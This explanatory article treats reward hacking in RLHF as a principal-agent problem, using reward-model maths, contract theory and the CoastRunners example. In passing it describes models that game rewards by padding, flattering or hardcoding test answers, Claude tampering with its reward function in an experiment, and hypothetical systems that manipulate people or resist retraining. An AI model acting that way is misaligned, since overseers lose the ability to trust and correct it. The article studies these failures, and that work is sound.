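# Reward hacking in RLHF as a principal-agent problem

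## What are RLHF and the principal-agent problem?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Human raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer a rater would choose, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly on those predictions. The principal-agent problem, a concept from economics and law, arises whenever one party, the principal, hands work to another, the agent, and cannot fully see what the agent does or knows. In both cases, someone rewards performance using an imperfect measure, which can rise without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. Machine learning researchers call this failure reward hacking.

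### One prompt through RLHF

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Developers then teach it to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on prompts paired with good human-written answers. These demonstrations are expensive, and there is seldom a single correct answer to copy for tone, tact or harmlessness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. RLHF therefore uses such comparisons to train the model.

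Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer. In a typical RLHF run, both answers would be samples from the developer's own model, but the record has the same form: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y$ and a rejected response $y'$. The record doesn't include the rater's reason for preferring GPT-4's answer, which was correct (Zuma left office in 2018) but also longer, more courteous and more cautious.

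To turn thousands of such choices into a numerical score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

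Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The formula also assumes that all raters choose by the same hidden scores, so any disagreement among them counts as noise. Liu and colleagues warn that this assumption can bias the result when raters want different things.

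The reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers commonly build it by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$ over all recorded comparisons. The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the network ranks correctly by one point and 1.31 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by one point, so wrong rankings change the network most.

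The finished reward model can score any answer to any prompt, including answers unlike any the raters saw. Developers need this because training uses more samples than any team of raters could score, but it also means that much of the scoring is extrapolation. The reward model's output is the proxy reward, the measured score that training raises in place of the true reward. The true reward is a number representing how well an answer serves what the developer wants, and nobody observes it in full.

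In the last stage the language model itself trains against the reward model. Researchers call the language model at this point a policy, written $\pi$, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage, and training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

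The first term is the expected score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ concentrates on responses that were improbable under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The classic algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them, raises the probability of those that score well, and limits how much each update can change the policy.

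One can write down the exact policy that maximises this objective. For a given prompt it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a line of algebra. For that prompt, the objective at any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two policies coincide, so the maximum lies at $\pi = \pi^*$.

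So training reweights what the model could already say. Suppose the reference policy gave the Zuma answer a probability of 70% and the Ramaphosa answer 30%, and the reward model scored the second answer two points higher. The optimal policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 76% with $\beta = 1$, 96% with $\beta = 0.5$, and only 34% with $\beta = 10$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to whichever response scores highest, right or wrong. A response with no probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its score. Real training only approximates this optimum. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular variant, rearranges the formula to express score differences through the policy's own probabilities, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

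Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model because it requires no further training of the policy. One draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Raising $n$ has roughly the same effect as lowering $\beta$ in training. In the example above, four draws contain at least one Ramaphosa answer 76% of the time, so best-of-four happens to match $\beta = 1$. Every use takes more compute, since the model must produce $n$ answers to deliver one, so developers also use the method to prepare training data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that, to train the model of that name, the chip maker NVIDIA drew several candidate answers to each chat prompt from another developer's model, kept the one that its reward model ranked best, and built fine-tuning conversations from the selected answers.

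### RLHF among other sources of reward in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, divides tasks by how easily the results can be checked. When a fixed rule or a test case can show whether an answer is right, that check supplies the reward. For all other tasks, according to the report, DeepSeek no longer uses the traditional method, RLHF with a reward model that outputs a single number. Instead, its developers wrote rubrics (explicit lists of criteria) and trained the language model itself to judge responses against them, using only a small set of human annotations.

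Others have kept more of the older method. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained a specialist "alignment teacher" for chat mainly by RLHF, using a mixture of data that included newly collected preferences. Its generative reward model writes an assessment before it scores, and compares every response with a fixed answer from an outside model, Gemma 4. By contrast, *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained without RLHF, because a program could check the answer to every prompt in the reinforcement learning data and the developers wanted to avoid the noise of a learned reward model. Reinforcement learning does not always include a KL penalty either, and the runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) omitted it.

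### The principal-agent problem

Suppose the owner of an office block hires a technician to maintain its lifts. She wants the lifts to run safely for years. She delegates the work because she lacks the skill to do it, and for the same reason she could not judge it even if she watched him. The technician also cares about his income, his free evenings and his other clients.

After each visit, the technician hands the lift's owner a signed service sheet, which looks the same whether he tested the brakes or glanced at them. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard, because the principal cannot observe what the agent does and must reward some signal of it. There is also hidden information, or adverse selection. Before he signs a contract, the technician knows how long a proper service takes him and how well he understands this make of lift, but the owner does not. A flat fee per visit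 appeals most to technicians who plan to spend little time on each one, and it may not cover the costs of those who would do the job thoroughly.

The owner can base pay only on what she can see. A fixed salary gives the technician no financial reason to take more care. Paying him per signed sheet rewards him for signing sheets even if he does the work carelessly. A bonus for every month without a breakdown comes closer to what she wants, but breakdowns also depend on old cables and careless tenants. The technician would bear risks he does not control and would ask for more money in return.

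A contract can sometimes remove the conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe one case, where the principal in effect sells the project to the agent, who pays a lump sum at the start and keeps everything it earns. The agent then bears the full consequences of his choices. This works when the agent's private knowledge concerns his costs, he is indifferent to risk, and he has the money. Few lift technicians, for example, could afford to buy the right to a building's lift revenue. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that, in general, the best available contract falls short of what the two parties could achieve with full information, because stronger incentives for the agent reduce the principal's share.

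So far the owner has known what she wants but been unable to see whether she is getting it. It is also hard to write down everything she wants. A *complete contingent contract* would state the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, and if a court could enforce it, the agent would have every incentive to act as the principal intends. Actual contracts are incomplete. The lift contract probably has no clause for a flooded shaft or for a manufacturer that stops making parts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It states no exceptions, yet neither party means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

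Some gaps in a contract arise because the parties failed to foresee what might happen, and others because of the cost of drafting and enforcing more terms. Gaps also arise from what economists call non-contractible qualities. These matter to the principal, but payment cannot depend on them because nobody can observe them or because an enforcer could not verify them at reasonable cost. How attentively a technician listens for a worn bearing is probably one such quality. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. In contracts between people, law and custom fill many of these gaps. For example, everyone understands that the lift contract does not oblige the technician to work in a burning building, although it does not state this exception.

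Economists treat incomplete contracts as normal and try to design good ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield urge AI researchers to treat reward functions the same way, and to expect that they will routinely fail to capture what the designer values.

### Reward hacking and the boat race

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that harm the principal's intent or do nothing to serve it. Intent covers everything the principal wants, including what nobody wrote down or measured. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which optimisation moves probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy reward while the true reward falls. The broader definition also covers wasted effort, such as visits that produce signed sheets but do the lifts neither good nor harm.

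The best-known illustration involves no human feedback. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would track the racing well enough and used it as the reward.

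The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course.

The learning algorithm had worked properly. DeepMind (2020) later analysed the case as one of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it doesn't have to find the goal by chance. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best. They don't if each one equals the change in some fixed measure of progress, because a boat that returns to its starting point then gains nothing overall. Points for targets that reappear don't meet this condition. The boat could gain points each time it circled, and circling was the better policy under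 those points.

OpenAI proposed human feedback as one of several remedies in 2016, and Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of it might have kept the boat from going in circles. This is plausible for a boat race, since anyone watching can quickly see that the boat is not racing. RLHF applies the same idea to language, but it trains the policy on a reward model's predictions of the raters' judgments. Those predictions are themselves a proxy, and the policy can exploit their errors.

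## In what sense is RLHF a principal-agent relation?

In RLHF the developer is the principal, the policy is the agent, and the reward model corresponds to the pay clause in a contract. The reward model resembles a pay clause more closely than the policy resembles an employee, because an employee arrives with his own wants and can turn the job down, whereas training shapes the policy's dispositions directly.

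### The reward model as a contract

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the relation as a contract, defined as a pair $(a, r)$. The reward function $r$ assigns a number to each combination of prompt and response. The action $a$ is a probability distribution over responses, which is the model's policy. The principal, who may be a developer, a user or a company, sees only the response sampled from this distribution. In the paper's example, the contract rewards a model for avoiding hate speech, but the model still produces responses that subtly convey harmful biases.

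In principal-agent theory, an agent can turn a contract down. Stanczak and colleagues count a model as rejecting its contract when it fails to converge on the desired output. This stretches the comparison too far, because failing to converge doesn't involve weighing the contract against other options, as a technician does when he declines a job. The owner must offer the technician better terms to change his mind, whereas the developer fixes a failed training run by changing the training settings or collecting more data.

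Hidden action also means something different in RLHF. The lift owner does not see what the technician does on his visit, whereas a developer can record every word its model produces and compute the probability of each one. But the developer often does not know whether the answer is right, and has no reliable account of how the network arrived at it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, carries over three information problems from economics. Moral hazard arises because nobody can fully observe the model's internal operations. Adverse selection arises because developers and users take on a network whose characteristics they cannot properly assess in advance. Non-verifiability arises when nobody can check whether an output meets the objective. This third problem is probably the most important for RLHF, because raters score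 the text of the answer, and a complete record of the model's computation would not help a rater who cannot tell whether the answer is true.

### Why rewards are incomplete

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match each reason that economists and lawyers give for incomplete contracts with a reason for misspecified rewards. The table below lists their pairs. The RLHF examples in the last column do not come from their paper.

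| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified | Example in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: the parties cannot think of every contingency | Bounded rationality, which leads to negative side effects | The rating guidelines omit a kind of request that nobody foresaw |
| Costly thinking and drafting | Costly engineering and design | The developer stops collecting comparisons before it has covered rare topics |
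| Non-contractibility: nobody can describe a quality clearly or verify it | Non-implementability: the reward would require solving an open learning problem | Raters cannot tell whether advice will turn out well in five years |
| Planned renegotiation | Planned iteration on rewards | The developer releases a model and later collects comparisons of its answers |
| Planned completion by a third party if there is a dispute | Planned completion by a third party | A reviewer decides cases that the guidelines leave open |
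| Strategic behaviour | Adversarial blinding and reward preservation | The developer hides from the reward model which system wrote an answer |

Some of these reasons are shortcomings, but planning to renegotiate can be the better choice even when a complete contract is feasible. A developer faces this choice when it decides whether to release a model now and revise the reward later. If it releases the model now, it accepts any harm the incomplete reward causes before the revision.

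Strategic behaviour carries over to RLHF least well, because developers and models do not bargain over the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a one-sided version, in which designers deliberately withhold information from a learning system. They cite a 2015 method that improved a network's classifications in a new setting by hiding information about its training setting. "Reward preservation" refers to a more advanced system that predicts a change to its reward and withholds information to prevent it.

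Their main conclusion is that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They base this on the nature of the task, not on measurements of how often rewards go wrong. The argument is persuasive for RLHF, because a finite set of comparisons has to represent what the developer wants in every possible conversation. But it shows only that the reward will differ from the developer's intent, not how much harm the difference will do. Training on an incomplete reward can still improve a model a great deal.

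### Weakly and strongly strategic systems

Economists treat human agents as strategic because people have their own goals and need incentives to put the principal's first. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that AI seems different, because the designer sets the system's goal and so in principle the two share it. In practice, the system learns from the specified reward, which differs from what the designer meant. A conflict of interest can therefore arise even though the system had no interests before training.

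They call a system *weakly strategic* when this divergence alone puts it at odds with its designer. Each then pursues its own measure of success, even at the other's expense. The boat that circled for points fits this description, since it had no plan to deceive anyone and did not tamper with the scoring system. A *strongly strategic* system would interfere with the arrangement itself by rewriting its reward function, altering its hardware or manipulating people. In 2018 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called their remarks on such systems speculative because nobody knew whether or how the systems would develop.

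The distinction affects what a developer can do about a faulty reward. If the system is weakly strategic, the developer can write a better reward and train again. A strongly strategic system might resist retraining, so the developer would also have to protect the ability to retrain it.

A model that pads its answers because longer answers score well is weakly strategic. It is harder to classify a model that wins approval by misleading its rater, because training on the rater's choices can produce answers that have the effect of manipulation without the model planning it.

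### Three links between intent and behaviour

A developer using RLHF conveys its intent to the model through raters and then a reward model, rather than by writing the reward function directly. Each of the three steps, from developer to raters, from raters to reward model, and from reward model to the model's behaviour, can fail even when the other two work.

LaCroix describes similar chains of proxies throughout machine learning, with predictive policing as the main example. The stated aim is to reduce crime. The system predicts where crime will occur, and it learns from past arrests because nobody can observe future crime. Arrest records measure police activity more accurately than they measure crime. Heavily policed areas produce more arrests, so the next model predicts more crime there and police departments send more officers.

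A rater may not judge answers as the developer intends. She has limited time to compare two answers using a set of guidelines. She may not know the subject, or may miss an error in a fluent answer. The guidelines may also leave out something the developer cares about.

Before any model trains on the results, RLHF already contains an ordinary principal-agent problem in which the developer is the principal and the paid rater is the agent. The developer wants careful judgements but cannot see how much care the rater takes. Paying her for each comparison rewards speed, and if she skims both answers and picks the more polished one, her entry looks the same as a careful one. The developer could pay a bonus for agreeing with other raters, but she can earn that by guessing what they will choose.

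Even if every rater judged perfectly, the reward model would still have to extrapolate from a limited number of comparisons. If the careful answers in the data are usually also the long ones, the reward model has little basis for separating care from length. As an example of reward hacking, Stanczak and colleagues describe a model trained to be helpful that learns to write long answers because they score higher.

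Training may fail to find the responses that the reward model scores highest, or it may find them for the training prompts but produce a policy that behaves differently on new ones. The KL penalty deliberately loosens the link between the reward model and the policy's behaviour by keeping the policy near the reference policy.

A little algebra shows how the errors combine. Let $u$ be the true reward for a response, $h$ the rater's judgement expressed as a score, and $r$ the proxy reward. Then $u = r - (r-h) - (h-u)$. Writing $\Delta$ for the change in an average when the trained policy replaces the reference policy gives

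$$\Delta u = \Delta r - \Delta(r-h) - \Delta(h-u)$$

Suppose training raises the average proxy reward by 3 points, while the reward model's overestimate of the raters' judgements grows by 1 point and the raters' overestimate of the true reward grows by 1.5. The true reward has then risen by 0.5. If further training brings the total gain in proxy reward to 4 points, and the total growth in the two overestimates to 1.8 and 2.7, the true reward is 0.5 below where it started.

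Nobody can do this calculation for a real model, because nobody observes $u$ or can put all three quantities on one scale. It is still useful for seeing which errors matter. If the reward model overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, the error cancels out, however large it is. Errors do damage when they differ between responses, because training shifts probability towards the responses that the reward model overrates most. A reward model can therefore predict raters' choices well on responses from the reference policy and still be badly wrong about the responses that training makes more likely.

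The algebra also shows that making the policy follow the reward model more closely does not always help the developer. More faithful judgements and a more faithful reward model both help, but when the score is faulty, a policy that stops short of maximising it may serve the developer better than one that fully maximises it.

### Developer, rater and user

So far the developer's intent has been the standard for alignment. LaCroix argues that alignment is always relative to a principal, so a model can be well aligned with one party and badly aligned with another. LaCroix analyses misalignment along three axes: how well the system's objective captures the principal's goals, what the principal can observe and verify, and which people count as principals. Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on the others. A developer could specify its own goals perfectly, observe everything, and still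 build a system that serves the developer at users' expense.

A user asks a chatbot for feedback on his business plan. He wants encouragement but also wants to keep his savings. The developer wants him to come back. A rater comparing two replies to the same prompt will never meet him and wants to follow the guidelines and finish the batch. His family would bear part of any loss but has no say in the conversation. LaCroix would call the family *stakeholders*, people the system affects, and would count developers and end users as *shareholders*, who create, deploy or use it.

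Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that agency law lets two or more people appoint one agent for the same matter as "coprincipals", and that it can be unclear whom an agent is acting for. The chatbot's users are in a weaker position than coprincipals normally are, because they can give instructions in the prompt only after the developer has chosen the raters and guidelines that determined the reward.

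RLHF usually combines differing preferences into a single score. LaCroix objects that aligning a model with average preferences smooths over legitimate differences between people. Optimisation can suppress minority preferences more than averaging would. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a brief answer, 40% prefer a detailed one, and the reference policy gives each half the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits a score difference of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the brief answer 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the brief answer 98% of the time. The minority then almost never gets the answer it prefers, even though every rater judged correctly by her own standards and the reward model predicts the overall split exactly.

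LaCroix accepts that developers could combine feedback in ways that preserve disagreement, and mentions *jury learning*, which keeps different evaluators' judgements separate instead of averaging them. LaCroix also expects alignment to become harder as a system becomes more general and reaches more varied groups of people. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, was easier to align because it had one narrow target and few people with a direct stake in it.

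LaCroix concludes that alignment is primarily a matter of governance, meaning the institutions that decide whose goals count and let people contest those decisions. This is convincing for conflicts between principals, but less so for failures that no principal wants, such as an invented citation that a rater did not check. Better checking would help the developer, the rater and the user alike.

### How far a model resembles an employee

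Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objects to comparing reward hacking to people gaming a pay scheme. Wages work because employees already want money, but a model does not start out wanting reward and is instead changed by it. Kolt makes the related argument that legal remedies such as profit sharing and penalties rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Developers could try to build self-interest in, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

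In RLHF, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network's parameters so that some responses become more probable. Reward is therefore not an offer that the model considers. An employer who could adjust employees' behavior this directly would not need to offer them something they already want.

The policy is also not risk-averse, unlike the lift technician, who charged more for accepting an uncertain bonus. The RLHF objective includes the average score, so a response that scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise is worth as much as one that always scores 5. The developer therefore doesn't need to compensate the policy for risk. Random noise in the ratings slows learning but tends to average out over many comparisons, whereas a consistent bias towards confident answers does not.

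The main obstacle for the principal in RLHF is the measure of performance, and the agent's attitude to risk matters little. A model has no risk aversion and no right of refusal, which ought to make the principal's task easier. Principals usually can't sell the project to a human agent because the agent fears risk and lacks money, but neither obstacle applies to a model. However, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the equivalent of selling a model the project is giving it the true human utility function, and no developer knows how to write that function down.

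Effort is harder to map onto RLHF. A technician who spends an hour on paperwork cannot spend it on the brakes, and he would prefer to do neither. Economic models of jobs with several tasks depend on this competition for effort. A language model does not get tired, so something else must make its tasks compete.

The KL penalty has the same mathematical form as an employee's cost of effort. An employee chooses how hard to work by weighing pay against that cost, and RLHF training maximises expected score minus $\beta$ times the divergence. But the developer chooses $\beta$ and can set it to zero, whereas an employer cannot eliminate an employee's fatigue.

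Nor does the penalty necessarily make one quality compete with another. Suppose an answer's length $\ell$ and accuracy $q$ vary independently under the reference policy, and the proxy reward is a sum $s(\ell) + t(q)$. The optimal policy then splits into two separate factors:

$$\pi^*(\ell,q) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\ell)\,e^{s(\ell)/\beta}\;\cdot\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(q)\,e^{t(q)/\beta}$$

Increasing the reward for length changes only the factor for length and does not affect accuracy. A fixed limit on total divergence would make the two compete, because making answers longer would leave less divergence available for making them more accurate.

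Qualities can also compete within the answer itself. In a 200-word reply, a sentence of praise takes the place of a sentence of correction. Some qualities exclude each other; for example, a reply cannot both endorse a mistaken claim and correct it. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), attributes the harm from optimising an incomplete proxy to "incompleteness and shared resources". This explanation does not require an agent who dislikes work. Any limited resource can play the role of effort if scored and unscored qualities both draw on it.

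Kolt gives another reason to doubt the analogy. Incentives may address the wrong problem, because human agents often cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it because they cannot do the task. Kolt's example is a customer service agent that gives inaccurate information about company policy when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Changing the reward will not supply a fact that the model never learned. But the same wrong answer could come from a model that had learned to sound certain because raters preferred certainty. One way to tell these cases apart is to reward the model for admitting ignorance. If it starts to do so, the old reward was at least part of the problem.

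### Does a trained model aim at reward?

Turner's best-known objection, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), goes deeper than the comparison with wages. He argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce systems whose main goal is reward. He defines a *reward optimiser* strictly, as a system that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The essay covers policy-gradient methods, including PPO.

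He argues that reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the strengthened computations probably concern rubbish and bins. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes this strengthening, it has no reason to seize the button, because training never reinforced any thought about doing so.

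Turner argues that selecting for systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that pursue reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce people who mainly pursue it. Selection for reward also favours anything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

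Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, disagreed in the discussion below the essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever leads to reward should outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, so training should tend to select the reward-seeking policy. The two policies earn the same reward only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden applied this argument to human feedback, where a model can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will be rated highest. Steve Byrnes replied that other features of the training algorithm, such as regularisation, could still favour a policy with slightly lower reward.

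The mismatch that Christiano and Finnveden rely on is always present in RLHF, so a model can usually gain from predicting the rater. Turner's example of the red object is therefore less reassuring here than it would be for a perfectly specified task. The mismatch does not show which goal, if any, a given model has acquired.

Turner's *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* distinguishes pursuing the reward signal for its own sake from finding unintended solutions that score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. In his view, nearly all observed reward hacking is of the second kind. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to tamper with its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, though this is only one experiment, on models that are now several generations old.

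He also withdraws part of his earlier case. He had argued that a system would form other goals before it learned about reward, but a language model has already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He accepts that different motives can produce identical behaviour, so even a model's written reasoning about "reward" is not conclusive evidence of its goal.

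The principal-agent analysis can predict reward hacking without settling it either, because it requires only that the policy behave *as if* it were maximising the score. One commenter on Turner's follow-up similarly argued that the two kinds of system would act alike except in unusual situations, such as a chance to overwrite the reward in the computer's memory. Another replied that the difference should still change a developer's priorities, because securing the reward function matters more if the system actually pursues reward.

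Best-of-$n$ sampling is the clearest case of "as if" behaviour, because it involves no training on the reward. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers to a question are confident, detailed and wrong, and that the reward model scores these above all the others. The user receives one of these answers 5% of the time with a single draw, 56% of the time with best-of-16, and 96% of the time with best-of-64. The model's parameters are the same throughout, and the model need not represent the reward, let alone want it, because selection alone produces the hacking.

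The "as if" reading has limits once training stops. Suppose training rewards a simple network for choosing the left of two levers until it always does so. If the developer then ends training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network will keep choosing the left one, whereas an employee who heard about the change would switch. Contract theory often predicts how people will respond to new terms, but those predictions do not apply to a policy that has stopped learning. If a developer discovers that its reward model overrates flattery, replacing the reward model will immediately change the output of best-of-$n$ sampling, but a policy that has already learned to flatter will keep flattering until the developer retrains it or intervenes in some other way.

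## Why does rewarding what can be measured distort the rest?

An employee with several duties can respond to a bonus for one of them by working harder or by neglecting the others. If the lift owner pays her technician for each signed service sheet, he can sign more sheets by hurrying the brake tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that a principal who can measure only some of the work should often pay less for the part she can measure, and sometimes nothing.

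### Pay for one task out of several

Economists had treated performance pay as a compromise between motivating people and exposing them to risk, but this theory predicted far more performance pay than employers offered. Home renovation contracts, for example, seldom reward the builder for finishing on time, although delays are common and can badly disrupt a household. Commercial construction contracts often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial buyers' greater ability to specify and check quality. Homeowners are less able to do this, so if they pay for speed, they may get careless work.

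They found the same issue in a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills covered by the tests.

In the model, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and creative thinking, which nobody can measure. She earns a fixed salary plus a bonus of $a$ for each unit of measured performance. She adds effort on basic skills until the last unit costs her as much as the bonus it brings. She also teaches some creative thinking without a bonus, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point. If she does some of both, the best bonus for the school is

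$$a = \frac{b_1 - b_2\,c_{12}/c_{22}}{1+\rho s^2\left(c_{11}-c_{12}^2/c_{22}\right)}$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the values to the school of one more unit of the teacher's effort on basic skills and on creative thinking. The terms $c_{11}$ and $c_{22}$ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as she does more of it, and $c_{12}$ measures how much more tiring each task becomes as she does more of the other. The teacher's aversion to risk is $\rho$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the error in the test.

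The denominator adjusts for risk and equals 1 when the agent does not mind risk, as in RLHF. In the numerator, $c_{12}/c_{22}$ is the amount of creative teaching that each extra unit of basic-skills teaching displaces. The numerator is therefore the value of the work the bonus adds minus the value of the work it displaces.

Suppose risk does not matter, each unit of basic-skills teaching is worth 1 to the school, and each unit displaces half a unit of creative teaching. If creative teaching is worthless, the best bonus is 1. If it is worth 1 per unit, the best bonus is 0.5. If it is worth 2, the best bonus is zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. If each unit of basic-skills teaching instead led the teacher to add half a unit of creative teaching, worth 1 per unit, the best bonus would be 1.5.

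Holmstrom and Milgrom obtain a starker result when an hour of either task is equally tiring. In their example, a builder divides his time between finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure, and attention to detail, which she cannot. They assume that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless to her. For a fixed fee, the builder works as many hours as he is content to work and willingly divides them as she asks. Any bonus for speed makes time spent on the schedule pay better than time spent on detail, so he puts every hour into the schedule. A penalty for speed makes him ignore the schedule and work fewer hours in total. The fixed fee is best even if he is indifferent to risk.

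Few builders would stop taking care in their work to earn a tiny bonus. A policy trained with a very small KL penalty comes closer to doing this, because a slight but consistent difference in score can move nearly all of its probability to one kind of response.

A principal can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that she should group the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak incentives. She can restrict activities that compete for the agent's time, too. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom to run errands during working hours than a salaried official, because the commission already gives him a reason to return to selling.

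Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees pay royalties of at most 10% of sales and keep the rest, whereas managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that strong rewards for current sales would draw salaried managers away from the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. A franchisee owns that value and so has a reason to protect it. The example fits the model, but it is a known pattern rather than a test of a new prediction. Prendergast (1999) surveyed research on incentives and reported more direct evidence that people shift their activities towards whatever their contracts reward. He expected employers to avoid explicit performance pay in complex jobs for this reason.

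### A measure that is right on average

Incentives can also misdirect effort within a single task. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) showed that contracts that pay for something other than the principal's objective generally fall short of the best outcome, even when the agent is indifferent to risk. He also showed that the best such contract depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

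Suppose half of the lifts need attention. The technician can tell which ones when he arrives, but the owner cannot. A unit of effort is worth 2 to her on a lift that needs it and nothing on one that doesn't. Her measure records each unit as 1 in both cases, so it is right on average. If effort $e$ costs him $e^2/2$ and she pays $a$ per measured unit, he exerts effort $a$ on every lift.

With perfect information, he would put effort 2 into the lifts that need it and none into the others, for an average gain of 1 per lift after his costs. With this measure, her best rate is $a=1$, which yields a gain of 0.5. If she raises the rate to 2, he puts the ideal effort into the lifts that need it but wastes so much on the others that the gain falls to zero.

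More generally, let $v$ be the value of a unit of effort in a given situation and $p$ the amount by which it raises the measure. With the same cost of effort, the best contract achieves this share of the ideal gain:

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[vp]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}[v^2]\;\mathbb{E}[p^2]}$$

The share is one half for the lifts. It reaches 1 only if $p$ is proportional to $v$ in every situation, so half the effort can go to the wrong place even when the measure is correct on average. A reward model would have this flaw if it gave equal credit for detail in every conversation when only half the users needed it.

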